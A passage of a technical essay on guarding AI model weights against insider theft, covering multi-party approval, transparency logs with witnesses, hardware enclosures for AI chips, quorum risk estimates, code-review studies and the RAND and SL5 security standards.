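and accept changes to $D_t$ only with the approvers' signatures.

Intel is developing a similar scheme for its own processors. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. Another approach involves outsiders. According to Sakurai, the Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Members may have to witness a machine in person, and a majority must vote to add it. This takes far more work than signing a certificate, but it gives customers evidence that does not come only from the owner.

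Sakurai's method does not protect against people with physical access to the company's own machines. They can attack a server that is on the list, and its identifier will still match. The actions of data-centre staff therefore also need a second person, even if the staff have no password for any server.

Technicians routinely replace failed memory modules, and fitting an interposer could look like such a repair. A company could require two technicians to open a server, and could remove the server from $D_t$ as soon as its case is open. The server would get the weights key again only after somebody had inspected it and enough approvers had signed it back onto the list. Apple is similarly strict with new PCC nodes. It photographs components in high resolution at the factory and fits each sealed server with a tamper switch. When the servers arrive, several teams compare records from independent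 sources while an outside observer watches.

The company should also give physical access and control of the host's operating system to different people, because TEE.fail requires both. A dishonest technician inside a data centre would then have to recruit or deceive an administrator. The separation doesn't help if the attacker owns the server, so the key service still needs the list of machines.

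### A record that its keeper cannot rewrite

Even with locked-down servers and a list of machines, enough dishonest approvers can put a bad software version into service. To detect this, an auditor needs a record that the company cannot secretly edit. An ordinary database is unsuitable because its administrator can delete rows.

A hash chain, the method behind the TPM's registers and Git's history, makes later changes detectable. Each new entry $e_i$ goes into a hash together with the previous result:

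$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

An auditor who wrote down the latest hash last month will notice if anyone alters an older entry. But checking one entry against the latest hash requires every entry after it, and few phones could download a million log entries before each request.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, solves this by hashing entries in pairs. A toy hash function is enough to follow the steps. Let $N(a,b)$ be the last two digits of $7a + 3b$. Suppose a log contains four versions of the approved list, whose hashes are 12, 45, 83 and 60. The log's operator combines the first two, then the last two, and then the two results:

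$$N(12, 45) = 19, \qquad N(83, 60) = 61, \qquad N(19, 61) = 16$$

The final number, 16, is the root. The operator signs and publishes it, and it depends on all four entries.

Suppose the key service needs to check whether the third version is in the log. It hashes its own copy of that version to get 83. The operator sends an inclusion proof, which consists of the numbers 60 and 19. The key service calculates $N(83, 60) = 61$ and then $N(19, 61) = 16$, which matches the published root. If someone had altered the third version so that its hash was 84, the same steps would give 68 and then 37, and the key service would reject it.

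The proof stays short as the log grows, because each additional hash doubles the number of entries the proof can cover. For a million entries, it needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with a typical 32-byte hash.

An auditor also has to check that the operator has only added entries. Suppose the auditor saved the root, 19, when the log had two entries. To show that the present log extends the old one, the operator sends a consistency proof, which here is 61, and the auditor calculates $N(19, 61) = 16$. The auditor does not have to download the entries again. When the old log's size is not a power of two, the proof works the same way but needs a few more hashes.

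If the operator had secretly replaced the first entry with one whose hash is 13, the new root would be 65. To deceive the auditor, the operator would need a number $x$ for which $N(19, x) = 65$. This is easy with the toy function, since 44 works, but finding such a number is impractical with a real hash function.

### Independent witnesses

With consistency proofs in place, the operator can cheat only by keeping two logs. The operator shows auditors a clean log and gives the key service another that includes the leaking version. Each log grows correctly, so both pass every test unless someone compares their roots.

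Witnesses automate the comparison. A witness is a computer run by someone independent of the operator, and it stores the last root it signed. When the operator publishes a new root, the witness requests a consistency proof and signs the new root only if the proof shows that the new log extends the one whose root it last signed. The key service accepts a root only if at least $q$ of the $n$ witnesses have signed it.

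The right value of $q$ follows from counting. If the operator wants signatures on two conflicting logs, each log needs $q$ witnesses, and any two groups of that size have at least

$$2q - n$$

members in common. An honest witness never signs both logs, so all the common members would have to be dishonest. With five witnesses and $q = 3$, a single dishonest witness could be enough. With $q = 4$, the operator would need three. However, the log then stops working when two witnesses are offline, whereas with $q = 3$ it can lose two and continue. The witnesses' independence matters as much as their number, since five computers under one cloud account have a single administrator.

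In Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, a log operator may sign a promise to add a certificate and add it later. Apple allows a delay of up to 24 hours for logs its devices accept. With a delay that long, a thief could copy the model weights before the entry appeared in the log. A key service should therefore require an inclusion proof under a recent, witnessed root before it releases anything.

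This requirement also keeps the log complete. A log contains only what people submit to it, and an administrator planning a theft has no reason to submit the leaking version of the software. But if the key service refuses software that is not in the log, the administrator has to log that version to use it.

### Who reads the log?

Witnesses check that nobody has rewritten the log. Neither they nor the phones that use PCC evaluate what the entries mean. If the administrator logs a version of the software that leaks the weights, every proof is still correct and every witness still signs. The log exposes this only if somebody reads the entry, examines the software behind it and reports the problem.

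The people who read PCC's published software are mostly outside researchers. Apple gives them parts of the source code, tools for checking the log and software that simulates a node on a Mac. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* also describes payments for reports, based on what an attacker could exploit and how it would affect users. Publishing the software helps only if skilled people spend time examining it. The malicious test files in xz were also public, but a developer discovered the backdoor only because his logins had become slow.

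An AI company will probably not publish its inference software, so it cannot count on curious strangers to read the log entries and has to assign particular people to do it. The approvers are good candidates for part of this work. Each could receive a message, through a channel the administrator does not control, whenever an entry with their signature appears. A program can look for entries that lack a build record or appear at unusual times, but only a person with access to the source code, such as an outside auditor, can judge whether an approved change was harmful.

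Someone also has to read the log before the leaking version receives the weights key, so a waiting period would help. The key service could wait some hours after a new measurement appears in the log before accepting it, and let any approver stop it during that time. Urgent repairs would then have to go through the emergency override.

### Updates that users can see coming

*Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, 2022) proposes a general way to control updates with a log and secure hardware. It starts from systems that split a secret among several servers so that breaking into one reveals nothing. But if one developer sets up all the servers, even at different cloud providers, anyone who steals that developer's password controls all of them.

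Giving each server to a different organisation solves the problem but is slow and expensive. At first, Meta needed months to bring an advertiser into a system that the two companies ran jointly. Some firms that guard customers' cryptocurrency instead run all the secure hardware themselves, and their customers cannot check how the firms set it up. If such a firm locks itself out of its machines, it can no longer repair mistakes.

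In the Berkeley design, the developer may run servers at several cloud providers, preferably with different makes of secure hardware, so that a flaw in one does not break them all. Each protected server contains a small, fixed program that outsiders can inspect, along with the developer's public key. An update works as follows:

1. The developer publishes the new code and puts its hash in an append-only log.
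2. The developer sends the code to each server with a signature.
3. The fixed program checks the signature and notifies users that an update is coming, with the new code's hash.
4. Users, or people acting for them, compare the hash with the log and can read the code.
5. The fixed program starts the new code in a sandbox, a restricted environment from which it cannot interfere with the fixed program.

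Without the sandbox, a malicious update might suppress the notice about itself. If a server runs code that is not in the log, its attestation gives users evidence they can show to anyone.

Dauterman and colleagues built a prototype on AWS's secure hardware that produced shares of a threshold signature. Each share took 15.8 milliseconds instead of 10.2. Most of the added time came from the sandbox, and it would hardly matter for an action as rare as approving software. This result doesn't carry over to running an AI model inside such a sandbox, which they did not test.

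The design detects bad updates but does not prevent them. Dauterman and colleagues acknowledge that it gives only limited protection if the developer is the attacker, because a developer can hide a backdoor in published code. For very sensitive applications, they suggest that developers give up the ability to update the software at all. Few AI companies could accept that for an inference server, whose software changes constantly. Giving up updates is more realistic for the small program that checks approvers' signatures.

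An AI company could strengthen the design by replacing the developer's single public key with the signing rule. The fixed program would then accept an update only if it had $k_t$ signatures and a witnessed log entry. A lone administrator could no longer install an update, and a dishonest group of approvers could not do so without leaving a record.

### Whose signatures may change an AI chip's rules?

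The same question arises on a much larger scale in a proposal for the chips themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research funder ARIA, describes a system called flexHEG that would place each AI chip, or a small group of chips, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could encrypt it, sign statements about it and, if configured to, enforce rules.

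One such rule could protect model weights. The guarantee processor could encrypt them before they left the enclosure so that only certain other flexHEG devices could decrypt them. An administrator could still move the file but could not run the model on any other hardware. Other rules could limit the size of training runs, restrict where chips operate, or require several states to approve a large new training run.

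The enclosure would also hold the chip's memory, putting it out of reach of the interposers used in 2025. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys and could also disable the chip permanently. It would have no connection to the guarantee processor, so nobody could trigger it remotely. Petrie and colleagues want the enclosure to withstand attacks even by states. They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules.

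A chip's owner, a quorum of states, or some group in between could set its rules. The chips might also have to install a firmware update regularly, for instance every three months, or stop working. These updates close security holes and let the rules adapt, but they also give power to anyone who can withhold a signature.

Suppose any $k$ of $n$ states can approve an update. Then $k$ states acting together can impose new rules on everyone, while

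$$n - k + 1$$

states can block every update by refusing to sign, and so shut down all the chips when the interval runs out. With nine states and $k = 7$, seven could impose rules, but any three could stop the chips. With $k = 5$, either would take five. Raising $k$ protects a minority from unwanted rules and at the same time lets a smaller minority switch everything off.

Letting chips keep running old firmware would remove the threat of a shutdown, but known security holes would stay open for as long as the states disagreed. A lower threshold for urgent repairs would be unsafe because the firmware enforces the rules, and a group that can install a "repair" can also install firmware that does not enforce them. Petrie and colleagues list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among possible baseline rules, which would presumably protect some ordinary uses from any later change, but only as long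 as updates cannot replace the code that provides this protection.

Under the proposal, the design would be fully open source so that all parties could examine it. Each state could then compile an update itself and compare the result with the version it is asked to sign, as with any reproducible build. This would help states that distrust one another, although a state with few chip experts might still have to rely on someone else's reading of the code.

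An AI company must make the same choice, on a smaller scale, for its own key service's software. To guard against pressure on all its employees at once, the company could enrol four employees and two outsiders, and require signatures from at least three employees and one outsider for any change to that software. Employees alone could not remove the signature check, and neither outsider could block a repair alone. Choosing outsiders in two countries would make it harder for one government to force a change.

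## How much does a second approver reduce risk, and what does it cost?

The thresholds in the earlier examples, such as two signatures from five approvers, came without an estimate of how much protection they give. A rough estimate starts from the chance $p$ that one approver is compromised in a given year. A compromised approver may be dishonest, coerced or deceived, or may have lost control of their key. If approvers fail independently of one another, the chance that at least $k$ of $n$ are compromised is

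$$P = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, p^{\,j} (1-p)^{n-j}$$

where $\binom{n}{j}$ counts the ways to choose $j$ people out of $n$.

If an action requires signatures from three of seven approvers, and each approver has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least three are compromised is about 0.0034%. Each of the 35 possible groups of three has a probability of $0.01^3 \times 0.99^4$ of being the only approvers compromised, and cases with four or more add almost nothing. A single approver would carry a 1% risk, so the quorum looks about 300 times safer.

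Now suppose there is also a 0.1% chance that one cause, such as a tampered review page, misleads everybody at once. If $c$ is that chance, the total risk is

$$c + (1-c)\,P \approx 0.10\%$$

This is thirty times the earlier result, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause.

The same method shows what a quorum costs in availability. If each approver is absent 20% of the time, three of seven are unavailable as a quorum whenever at most two people are present:

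$$\sum_{j=0}^{2} \binom{7}{j}\, 0.8^{\,j}\, 0.2^{\,7-j} \approx 0.47\%$$

A company that needed 200 approvals a year would have about one delayed until somebody returned. The table applies the same inputs to other thresholds. The inputs are all illustrative, not measured.

| Signatures needed | Risk if approvers fail independently | Risk with a 0.1% common cause | Chance of too few approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
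| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1.1% | 20% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 36% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% | 10% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.67% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.0034% | 0.10% | 0.47% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.000005% | 0.10% | 26% |

Moving from three of seven approvers to four of five makes independent failure almost 700 times less likely, but the total risk hardly changes, and too few approvers are available a quarter of the time. The company would do better to remove the common cause of failure. Adding approvers without raising the threshold increases risk. Requiring two of five is about ten times riskier than requiring two of two, because ten pairs could approve a bad change instead of one.

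### What approvers have in common

Shared equipment is a common cause of failure. If all the approvers use the same laptop model and software, one flaw may let an attacker into every machine. Bybit's three signers all relied on one web page.

Two approvers from different departments are more independent than two from one team. Approvers on the same team share a manager, who can press both to sign before a launch and replace anyone who objects.

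Friends tend to check each other's work less carefully. Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security, warn in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* of a "halo effect", in which managers assume well-liked employees are trustworthy. Approvers can make the same mistake about colleagues they like.

Letting the requester pick the approver makes any weak approver much more dangerous. Suppose the administrator in the running example needs one more signature from four colleagues, one of whom approves everything without reading it. If the administrator can choose, they will send the leaking version to that colleague. If the system chooses at random, the chance of reaching that colleague is one in four. The system must also keep the same approver if the administrator withdraws and resubmits the request. Otherwise, the administrator can keep resubmitting until the system picks that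 colleague.

After two hundred harmless requests, the approvers can all fall into the habit of signing without reading, because it saves time and has never caused trouble.

### A model of dishonesty in groups

Proposing a crime to a friend is also safer than proposing it to a stranger. *Using permissioned blockchains for security risk mitigation* (Alas, 2021), a master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, estimates the difference with help from a criminology expert. It assumes that a friend would report such a proposal 1% of the time, a very close colleague 10%, an ordinary colleague 90%, and an unknown auditor 99.9%.

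The chance that a person acts dishonestly in a given year is then

$$p = w\,\big[1 - (1-f)^r\big]$$

Here $w$ is the chance that the person would commit the crime if they did not fear getting caught, which Alas sets at 0.8 for white-collar crime. The factor $f$ comes from a table and depends on the prize, the punishment and the chance of getting caught. The exponent $r$ reflects what the person has to lose, and is 1/3 for top executives, 1/2 for experienced professionals and 10 for people with nothing to lose.

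Suppose an experienced engineer could earn €1 million by leaking the weights and would go to prison if caught. Acting alone, the engineer has a 0.1% chance of getting caught, which gives an $f$ of 0.05 and a $p$ of about 2%. Requiring a signature from an ordinary colleague raises the chance of getting caught to 90%, which lowers $f$ to 0.0002 and $p$ to 0.008%. The colleague must also be willing, and if both face the same odds, the chance that they both go ahead is about one in 160 million. If the second approver is a friend, the chance is about one in 15,000, which is 10,000 times higher.

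These figures apply to a person with a net income of €2,000 a month. Alas scales the prize with income, so an engineer who takes home five times as much would be equally tempted by €5 million.

In the thesis's example of software review, one developer in 10,000 is willing to insert a backdoor. If developers can fake their reviews, the chance that someone in a group of 10,000 does so within a year is about 63%. With a real reviewer, the chance falls to about 0.01%, because a dishonest developer must be paired with a dishonest reviewer.

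A longer case study concerns a small cryptocurrency run by two friends and an outside auditor, in which one of the friends has decided to steal from it. The thief has about a six in a billion chance of succeeding by recruiting both of the others, but almost a 1% chance by tampering with a software build that nobody else checks. An attacker who can avoid the approvers has little reason to bribe them, so a company gains more from checking its builds independently than from adding a fourth signature.

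Alas also assumes that managers may have up to 100% control over the people below them, because they can replace a team with one they prefer. To keep participants from becoming friends, the thesis suggests changing the group every few months or having some members take part remotely, without contact with the others. The possibility that a conspirator will confess offers little protection, since Alas uses data from past conspiracies to estimate the chance at between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 200,000 per person per year.

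Most of the other inputs are assumptions, and the thesis did not test them against real behaviour. One entry in the table treats a billion euros as less tempting than a million. The ranking, in which a friend is a weaker check than a stranger, is much more believable than the probabilities.

The backdoor calculation also assumes that an honest reviewer always notices the backdoor. Let $a$ be the share of dishonest developers, $N$ their number and $d$ the chance that an honest reviewer spots the backdoor. The chance of at least one success becomes

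$$1 - \Big[1 - a\,\big(a + (1-a)(1-d)\big)\Big]^N$$

With $a = 0.0001$, $N = 10{,}000$ and $d = 1$, this gives the 0.01% in the thesis. If reviewers spot 90% of backdoors, the risk rises to 9.5%, and if they spot half, it rises to 39%. In both cases, almost all of the risk comes from honest reviewers missing backdoors rather than from conspiracies.

The true figure should be lower, because a fair chance of getting caught deters people from trying. But a planted flaw may look like an honest mistake, and then its author can apologise and try again.

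### How often do reviewers notice a planted flaw?

Experiments suggest that $d$ is well below 1. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues recruited 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays, in which the researchers had planted one of two flaws at random. One flaw let an attacker slip commands into a database query, a well-known attack called SQL injection. The other let the program accept a negative number, which a user could exploit.

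The participants did not know at first that the study was about security. After the review, the researchers told them that the change contained a vulnerability, without naming the type, and let them look again. Many who had missed the flaw then found it, but 60 of the 146 (41%) still missed it. Reviewers found the textbook flaw much more easily than the other.

In a second experiment, reported in *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) divided 150 participants into four groups to review code with two planted flaws: an error message that revealed sensitive information and an outdated encryption method. One group received no special instructions, and another was told to look for security problems. The other two were told the same and also worked through a checklist, either a general one or a short one tailored to the planted flaws. The instruction alone made reviewers eight times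 as likely to find a vulnerability. Taken literally, that means reviewers without it had at most a one-in-eight chance. Neither checklist added a significant improvement.

An approval page could therefore include a plainly worded question about whether the change might send weights or user data anywhere new. The question costs nothing to add, and the experiment suggests it works better than a long form.

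A second reviewer helps less than multiplying the reviewers' miss rates would suggest, because some flaws are hard for everyone to find. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of easy flaws and 90% of hard ones, and half of all flaws are hard. One reviewer misses 50% of flaws. Two reviewers would miss 25% if they failed independently, but here they miss 41% because both usually overlook the hard ones. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites earlier research describing manual review as expensive and impractical because finding a vulnerability takes several people.

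Evidence from real projects is mixed. Braz and colleagues cite a study of more than three thousand open-source projects that concluded that review reduces security bugs. Research on Chromium, the project behind Google's browser, contradicted the finding that more reviewers help, and only about 1% of Chromium's review comments concerned possible security flaws. Reviewers may also be reading less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that by June 2026 human comments per thousand lines had fallen to less than half their early-2024 level, even on changes with no trace of AI.

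The two experiments tested people who reviewed unfamiliar code alone and had nothing at stake. A company's approvers know their own software and can test it, which should help them. But the planted flaws imitated honest mistakes, and an insider would try to hide a flaw. No published study appears to measure how often a second approver stops a malicious request, so nobody can say with confidence how much protection multi-party approval gives.

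A company can measure how well its approvers catch problems by occasionally submitting a harmless change with a planted flaw. The key service should refuse that version even if the approvers accept it, so that it cannot reach a real server.

### Can more people make security worse?

Sagan made this argument about guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to add guards, but Sagan warned that this could backfire in three ways. Each added guard is one more person who might be working for the attackers. Guards might pay less attention because they expect a colleague to act, which Sagan called social shirking. Managers who feel safer might take greater risks, which he called overcompensation.

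In his example of shirking, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the group succeeds whenever at least one member does, its effectiveness is

$$E(n) = 1 - (1 - e_n)^n, \qquad e_n = 0.75 - 0.15\,(n-1)$$

Two guards reach 84%, three 83% and five only 56%. At six, individual effectiveness is zero and the group is useless.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends on the assumed numbers. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the group's effectiveness peaks at about 92% and never collapses. With a factor of 0.95, it approaches 100%. Bunn found such a decline more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, but pointed out that no public data show how strong the effect is.

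Bunn also argued that a larger force allows a better division of work. With enough people on duty, a site can require two to be present wherever one insider could cause a catastrophe. Guards of Russia's nuclear weapons work under a three-person rule.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) presents a computer simulation based on Sagan's three ideas. Infiltrators made the system backfire, and shirking made it less efficient. An earlier version kept the capacity to supervise guards fixed, so infiltration became easier as the force grew. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is consistent, but not how often real guards behave this way.

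The argument about infiltrators is weaker for approvers than for guards. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. A guard may be able to steal alone, but one approver's signature releases nothing if two signatures are required. A larger group still gives a dishonest approver more potential accomplices, as the two-of-two and two-of-five rows show.

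Shirking is the more serious problem for approvers. The author of a change may be less careful because someone will check it, and each approver may assume the other has read it. A company can counter this by giving the approvers different tasks. One could read the code while the other rebuilds the program and compares its hash. Each would sign a statement of what they checked. But if only one person reads the code, nobody catches what that person misses. For the most sensitive changes, two people should read the code separately and record their findings before they see each other's.

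Bunn added that hurried expansion can mean tired guards, weaker background checks and less training. A company that needs more approvers before a launch faces the same temptation to rush vetting and training. According to a transcript from CISAC (2017), a security research centre at Stanford University, Sagan later recalled that his exchange with Bunn made them both realise how little good empirical work existed on insider threats.

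### Delay, staffing and lockout

In *Security at Extreme Scales*, Grosse (2019), Google's former head of security and privacy engineering, judged that attacks by rogue insiders and very advanced outsiders rarely succeed but could be catastrophic. Even so, he described making two-person control productive as a "cutting-edge area" of security work.

The direct cost of a second approver is easy to estimate. If the approver spends an hour on each of ten changes a week, the company pays for a quarter of a full-time job. Combining changes into one weekly release requires fewer approvals, but it gives reviewers more to read at once and delays fixes.

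Round-the-clock cover costs much more. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness, so keeping two approvers on duty takes at least nine. Most companies would instead wake someone who is on call, and a person woken at three in the morning is unlikely to review code well. Approvers in several time zones avoid this, but enrolling them in person requires travel.

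A quorum need not make lockout more likely, because a sole administrator can also lock an organization out. *Who Must You Trust?* recounts the case of Terry Childs, who had become the only administrator of a network that carried many of San Francisco's city services. In 2008, after an argument with a new boss who wanted to audit the network, Childs refused to hand over the passwords, saying he did not want unqualified people to damage the network. A court convicted him in 2010, sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered him to pay $1.5 million for the cost of regaining control.

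If approval requires three of seven people, five would have to refuse to block it. Absences are not independent either. Holidays, network failures and events like the pandemic that kept the DNS root's officers at home can remove several approvers at once, so the 0.47% estimate is probably too optimistic.

### Emergency overrides

Many emergencies do not require an override. If the previous software version is still on the approved list, the administrator can return to it without new signatures. The company can also let any single approver pause key releases for an hour. A dishonest approver could abuse this to cause an outage, but not to steal anything.

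Some problems will still require a new version before the normal quorum can meet, so the company needs an override. If we again assume that each of the seven approvers has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 6.8%, so an override that any of them can use alone is riskier than a single administrator. Requiring two of the seven lowers the risk to 0.20%, which is still sixty times the risk under the normal rule.

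An alarm helps only if someone can respond in time. Copying a one-terabyte weights file over a connection of ten gigabits per second would take about 13 minutes, so an emailed alert that the security team reads in the morning would be too late to stop it.

For a key service, an override might work like this:

1. Two on-call approvers from different teams sign the request and give a reason.
2. The key service alerts all the other approvers and the security team, through a channel that the two do not control.
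3. It waits 30 minutes, during which anyone alerted can stop the request.
4. It then accepts the new version for 12 hours. After that, the version comes off the list unless the normal quorum has approved it.
5. On the next working day, people who took no part compare the log and the code with the stated reason.

The wait prolongs the outage, but a company can recover from half an hour without service more easily than from a theft of weights, which it can't undo. If a delay could injure someone, as in a hospital system, the wait would be a bad idea, and the company would have to rely more on the alarm and the later review.

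Frequent overrides train people to ignore the alarm. If staff use the override every week, the normal process is probably too slow, and the company should fix that first. An override that nobody has used may fail in an emergency. *Who Must You Trust?* advises organisations to practise their emergency plans and to build recovery steps into regular work, for instance by replacing a certificate every month. Approvers could rehearse the override with a test key, which would also show whether anyone answers the alarm.

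### When approval is worth its price

A second approval pays for itself when the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost:

$$b \cdot d \cdot D > C$$

Here $b$ is the chance that a request is malicious or seriously wrong, $d$ the chance that the approver stops such a request, $D$ the damage the request would do, and $C$ the cost of the review and the delay. Suppose one request in 100,000 is bad and approvers stop half of those. If a bad request would lead to the theft of model weights and cost the company $1 billion, each approval is worth $5,000, far more than an hour of an engineer's time costs. If the request is to restart a server and a mistake would cost $10,000, the approval is worth five cents.

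Actions that nobody can undo usually do the most damage. A second approval is therefore worth requiring for adding software or machines to the approved lists, changing the approvers or the number of approvals needed, decrypting the backup key, and copying weights out of protected storage. It is also worth requiring for switching off the log, because that hides later actions. One person can restart an approved version, read performance figures or pause key releases, provided the system records these actions.

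Requiring a second approver is harder for research on the model weights themselves, because a colleague who had to approve every experiment would soon stop reading the requests. Approvers could instead review a locked-down research environment once, including the limits on what can leave it, and let researchers run experiments inside it without further approval.

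## What do security standards for AI labs ask of staff?

A company can start from published standards when deciding which actions need a second approver and whom to trust as one. RAND, an American research institute, has written one for AI labs. Another comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI developers, data-centre operators and government. Both standards adapt NIST SP 800-53, the US standards agency's catalogue of security controls. Each control is a short requirement, often with blanks that an organisation fills in for its own systems.

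### Five levels of attacker

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a lab at that level could expect to stop.

| Security level | Attackers a lab should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised criminals and insiders |
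| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable cyber institutions, such as state agencies |
| SL5 | The same institutions' top-priority operations |

The top level, SL5, is far above the others. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the Task Force's draft (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), compares an SL5 attacker to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. Such an attacker can spend years and up to $1 billion on an operation, and use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades.

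Insider threats first appear at SL3, but a state has more ways to create an insider than a criminal gang does. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists bribery, extortion and "candidate placement" (getting an agent hired) among attacks that work through people. Checks before hiring help mainly against placed candidates. Someone who was honest when hired can be bribed or threatened years later, so a lab also needs to repeat the checks, monitor staff and require two-person control.

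### RAND's framework for level 3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) proposes 262 controls to protect model weights against organised cybercrime and insiders. The controls address 31 kinds of attack that RAND considers highly feasible. A lab can introduce them gradually, and RAND designed them to take six to 12 months to implement.

That schedule means five to ten controls a week, which is fast, but a well-run company probably has many of them already. RAND has also saved labs a lot of work choosing controls. NIST's catalogue has 131 controls and enhancements for access control alone, according to *Access Control (AC)* from FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies.

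For most labs, SL3 is the more realistic target. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the SL5 Task Force, reports in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at AI developers falls short of SL5. It expects that, without a change of course, labs will automate AI research before they reach that level.

### What the SL5 draft covers

The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, wants labs to be able by 2028 or 2029 to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. Its first draft, version 0.1, came out in March 2026 and focuses on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and a vetted workforce. The online edition, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), was last updated on 4 June and has 43 controls in ten families. This count is not comparable with RAND's 262, because a lab would also need most of the controls in existing government baselines.

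The draft's main use case is a lab close to fully automating AI research. The lab works on a network with no outside connections. The network contains weight enclaves, isolated groups of machines that hold the weights of "covered models", the models the lab has decided need SL5 protection. Every machine on the network, and every desk where staff use it, must be in a Red Zone, a shielded area built to US government standards for secret work.

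The draft's acknowledgements include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. Thiergart and colleagues note that the people listed do not necessarily endorse everything in the document.

### Dual authorization with a custodian

In control AC-3(2), NIST tells organisations to "enforce dual authorization", meaning approval by two people, for privileged commands or other actions of their choice. It suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, and asks organisations to consider the risk of delay where public safety depends on an immediate response.

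Thiergart and colleagues tell labs to focus on operations that involve covered models or the keys protecting them. At least one person who approves any operation involving model weights must be a custodian, an employee at the highest of five sensitivity levels. In the running example, the administrator's new software version could not receive the weights key until a custodian approved it.

The signing rule can include this condition. If $A$ is the set of listed approvers who have signed the change and $C_t$ is the set of custodians on the current list, the key service should require

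$$\#A \geq k_t \;\wedge\; A \cap C_t \neq \varnothing$$

Suppose the company has five approvers, two of them custodians, and requires two signatures. Each approver again has an illustrative 1% chance of being compromised in a year and is absent 20% of the time. Without the custodian condition, the chance that enough approvers are compromised to approve a bad version is 0.10%. The condition lowers this only to 0.07%, because seven of the ten possible pairs include a custodian. It also raises the chance that the available approvers cannot approve a version from 0.67% to 4.3%, because both custodians may be away at once.

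Most of the condition's benefit depends on how well the lab vets its custodians. If better vetting makes each custodian ten times less likely to be compromised than a colleague, the risk falls to about 0.006%. The draft lists the limits of private vetting among its main open questions. A third custodian among the five would cut the chance of a delay to about 1.2%.

The draft lets a lab enforce dual authorization with either split-key methods or an approval workflow. A lab that chose the workflow could comply with the wording and still leave the administrator of the server running it able to bypass the rule.

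The draft also doesn't specify how approvers prove their identity to the machine or what they see before they approve. Its only control on identification and authentication covers AI accelerators. Staff logins presumably fall under the existing baselines, but a lab that follows the SL5 text alone could let custodians approve weight operations with a password while its chips identify themselves with keys held in hardware. Security keys and a trusted display would fill both gaps.

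### Five sensitivity levels for staff

The draft assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to its access to covered models and critical infrastructure. Higher levels add further obligations.

| Level | Checks and monitoring | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Basic checks, with periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | A standard confidentiality agreement and an acknowledgement of monitoring |
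| SenL-3 | Stricter than at the lower levels | Reporting foreign contacts and accepting limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with referees | Acknowledging the dual authorization rules and giving notice of travel |
| SenL-5 (custodians) | Interviews and intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving the company |

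In the March version, everyone fills in a "Private SF-86". The real SF-86 is the long questionnaire the US government gives to people who need a security clearance. The company then checks the answers against whatever sources it may lawfully use.

The company rescreens employees every 18 months at SenL-1, shortening to every 13 months at SenL-5. It also rescreens employees when they move to a more sensitive role or when its monitoring flags them. If someone accepts a bribe at a random moment between two screenings, the next screening comes nine months later on average at SenL-1 and six and a half months later for a custodian, and it may not uncover the bribe. Rescreening alone is therefore too slow to stop a theft that takes minutes.

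NIST's control PM-12 calls for an insider threat programme that monitors staff by combining technical records with information from elsewhere in the organisation. According to NIST, human resources records are especially important because some insider crimes follow long periods of disgruntled behaviour or conflict with colleagues. NIST also warns that using these records raises serious privacy concerns, and says lawyers should be involved.

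Under the SL5 draft, warning signs can lead to suspension of an employee's access. If the employee is one of five people who approve software, and removing an approver takes four signatures, all four colleagues would have to sign before the suspect could no longer approve software. The key service could let one authorised person suspend an approver at once, without changing the number of signatures required. Abuse of this power could delay a release but could not get a bad version approved.

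### Two people in the room

Only custodians may enter a Red Zone unescorted. Everyone else, including vendors' technicians and staff at SenL-4, must have a custodian with them continuously, and the lab must log what they do. Two authorised people must be present at all times, which presumably means whenever anyone is inside.

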